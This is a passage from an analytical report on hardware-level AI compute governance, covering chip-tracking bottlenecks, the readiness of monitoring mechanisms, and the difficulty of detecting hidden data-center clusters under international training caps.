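A retrofit could put a guarantee processor in a spare slot. The trays in Nvidia's NVL72 rack have eight drive slots, and Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly. But its confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data, blocked such access when Petrie and Aarne wrote, so Nvidia might have to change that mode. Someone could also divert accelerators before technicians added the new parts. Diversion is harder when the guarantee processor is part of the accelerator's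 silicon, because the factory makes both from the same masks.

For new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the mechanism to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's estimates give a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years, including four years for the chips to spread widely enough after development.

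Both timetables could be too optimistic for a fixed training cap. For their second period, Petrie and Aarne assume that sales of new chips keep growing fast enough to make old ones uncompetitive. But an uncompetitive chip still performs as many operations as before. If a treaty forbids any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a warehouse of old H100s remains a danger as long as the chips work, even if leading developers no longer want them.

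Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Without a complete working version of FlexHEGs, many of those data centers will probably open with ordinary chips.

### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into seven that monitor chips, six that verify claims about them and seven that enforce rules. It also rates how close each is to use. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

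| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, location checks in software, chip registries, external limits on cluster networks |
| Needs research | FLOP counting on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG claims, embedded off-switches, hardware-enforced licenses |
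| Speculative | Bandwidth limits built into chips, shared cryptographic control of training runs |

Everything in the top row needs people to collect information or act on it. Most of the limits that would work without an observer are in the bottom two rows.

Some mechanisms are less ready than they look. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. A regulator could use these counters at a cooperative cloud company, but shouldn't trust them on a smuggler's chips.

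The taxonomy's ratings come from published research, and where sources disagreed, it used the more cautious rating. This helps explain why it rates hardware-enforced licenses as needing research, although Petrie expected a robust firmware version to take about six months. His estimate covers building the license check, but the taxonomy's rating also depends on whether the check would withstand a determined attacker who has the chip.

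### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to bring under a limit than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe four bottlenecks:

- **Lithography:** only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips.
- **Fabrication:** TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors.
- **Memory:** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor.
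- **Packaging:** TSMC dominates the process that joins the processor and memory into one unit.

Inspectors could compare records from these stages. An H100 uses five working stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered 5 million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported only 900,000 finished chips, 500,000 stacks would be missing, enough for 100,000 more chips. Some might be defective, but the plant would have to account for them.

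Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from fabrication to a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the system, and factories that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. If tracking failed, governments could halt all production of new AI chips. The small number of factories makes this technically possible, but it would be extremely expensive, and the paper doesn't assess the politics.

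Chips are hardest to track between the factory and the data center. Epoch AI notes that chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server assembler, and that installation can take weeks or months after the hardware is delivered. If chipmakers now ship about 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter, as the growth rate suggests, a one-month delay would put about 3 million in transit at any time.

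The system would weaken if other producers caught up. Every new chipmaking country would have to admit inspectors, and any country that refused could supply buyers who wanted unrestricted chips. Chinese factories already make AI processors for Huawei without EUV machines, so controlling ASML's most advanced equipment isn't enough by itself. A project could also use a larger number of older chips in place of the newest ones.

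Experts disagree about how long the concentration will last. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one analyst who considers China generations behind in important equipment and another who sees its chips approaching recent Western designs. It also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's chip industry. Mandatory off-switches could have the same effect. The taxonomy therefore warns that governments may lose the power to require the mechanisms that take longest to develop before those mechanisms are ready.

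### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips into those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They argue that as violations come to require less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail. Inspectors know where the monitored chips are and which factories make new ones, but the smaller a hidden site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

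| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What it could blend in with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers of at least this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Up to 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

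The smallest of these sites would fit in a 12-meter shipping container, and the largest in a building of about 2,000 square meters. The largest stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

The main evidence for a detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from one classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that searches satellite images for data centers. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also rises as chips become more efficient. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 for about 1.7 times the power, so a 10 MW site full of B200s would hold about 13,000 H100-equivalents.

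A detection limit of 10,000 chips is adequate for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site of that size would need about eight years to reach the cap, but it is useless for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The analysis also considers sites one at a time. A project could spread 10,000 chips across ten buildings and train with DiLoCo, and each building would be much harder to spot. But more sites mean more staff, leases and deliveries that could reveal the project. If each site independently had a 10% chance of discovery in a year, investigators would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Whistleblowers may therefore be more useful than satellites for finding small sites.

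Owners can also disguise a large site, for example as a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the country, some using as much as 500 MW. Like AI data centers, they use a lot of power day and night, so electricity records alone might not be enough to tell the two apart. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

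They also try to put an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They expect further research to trace many of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI couldn't assign to a named company, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is weak because Epoch AI calculates the unassigned amount by subtracting its estimates for known owners from the total (*Methodology*), so any error in those estimates changes it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), one mistake involving Oracle had inflated the unassigned amount by around 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the proposed limit.

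Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location either. Epoch AI had identified data centers holding only about 15% of the total, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Its search covered only large, visible sites, so a government with access to company records could locate many more. But it would still have to check that the chips were at the recorded locations.

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that, as the cap falls, finding hidden chips gets harder fastest, but they may underestimate how much harder it would become to track new ones. They consider tracking largely independent of the cap because every chip is tracked anyway. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, 79 missing H100s could be enough to break the limit within a year. At the shipment rate estimated above, the system could lose at most about two chips in a million each year, and theft or false paperwork could easily cause larger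 losses.

Usage licenses would make it less important to find newer chips, because those at a hidden site would stop working without renewals. Inspectors would still have to find the chips made before licensing began. By the estimate above, these already amounted to about 42 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026, and manufacturers are adding more every quarter.
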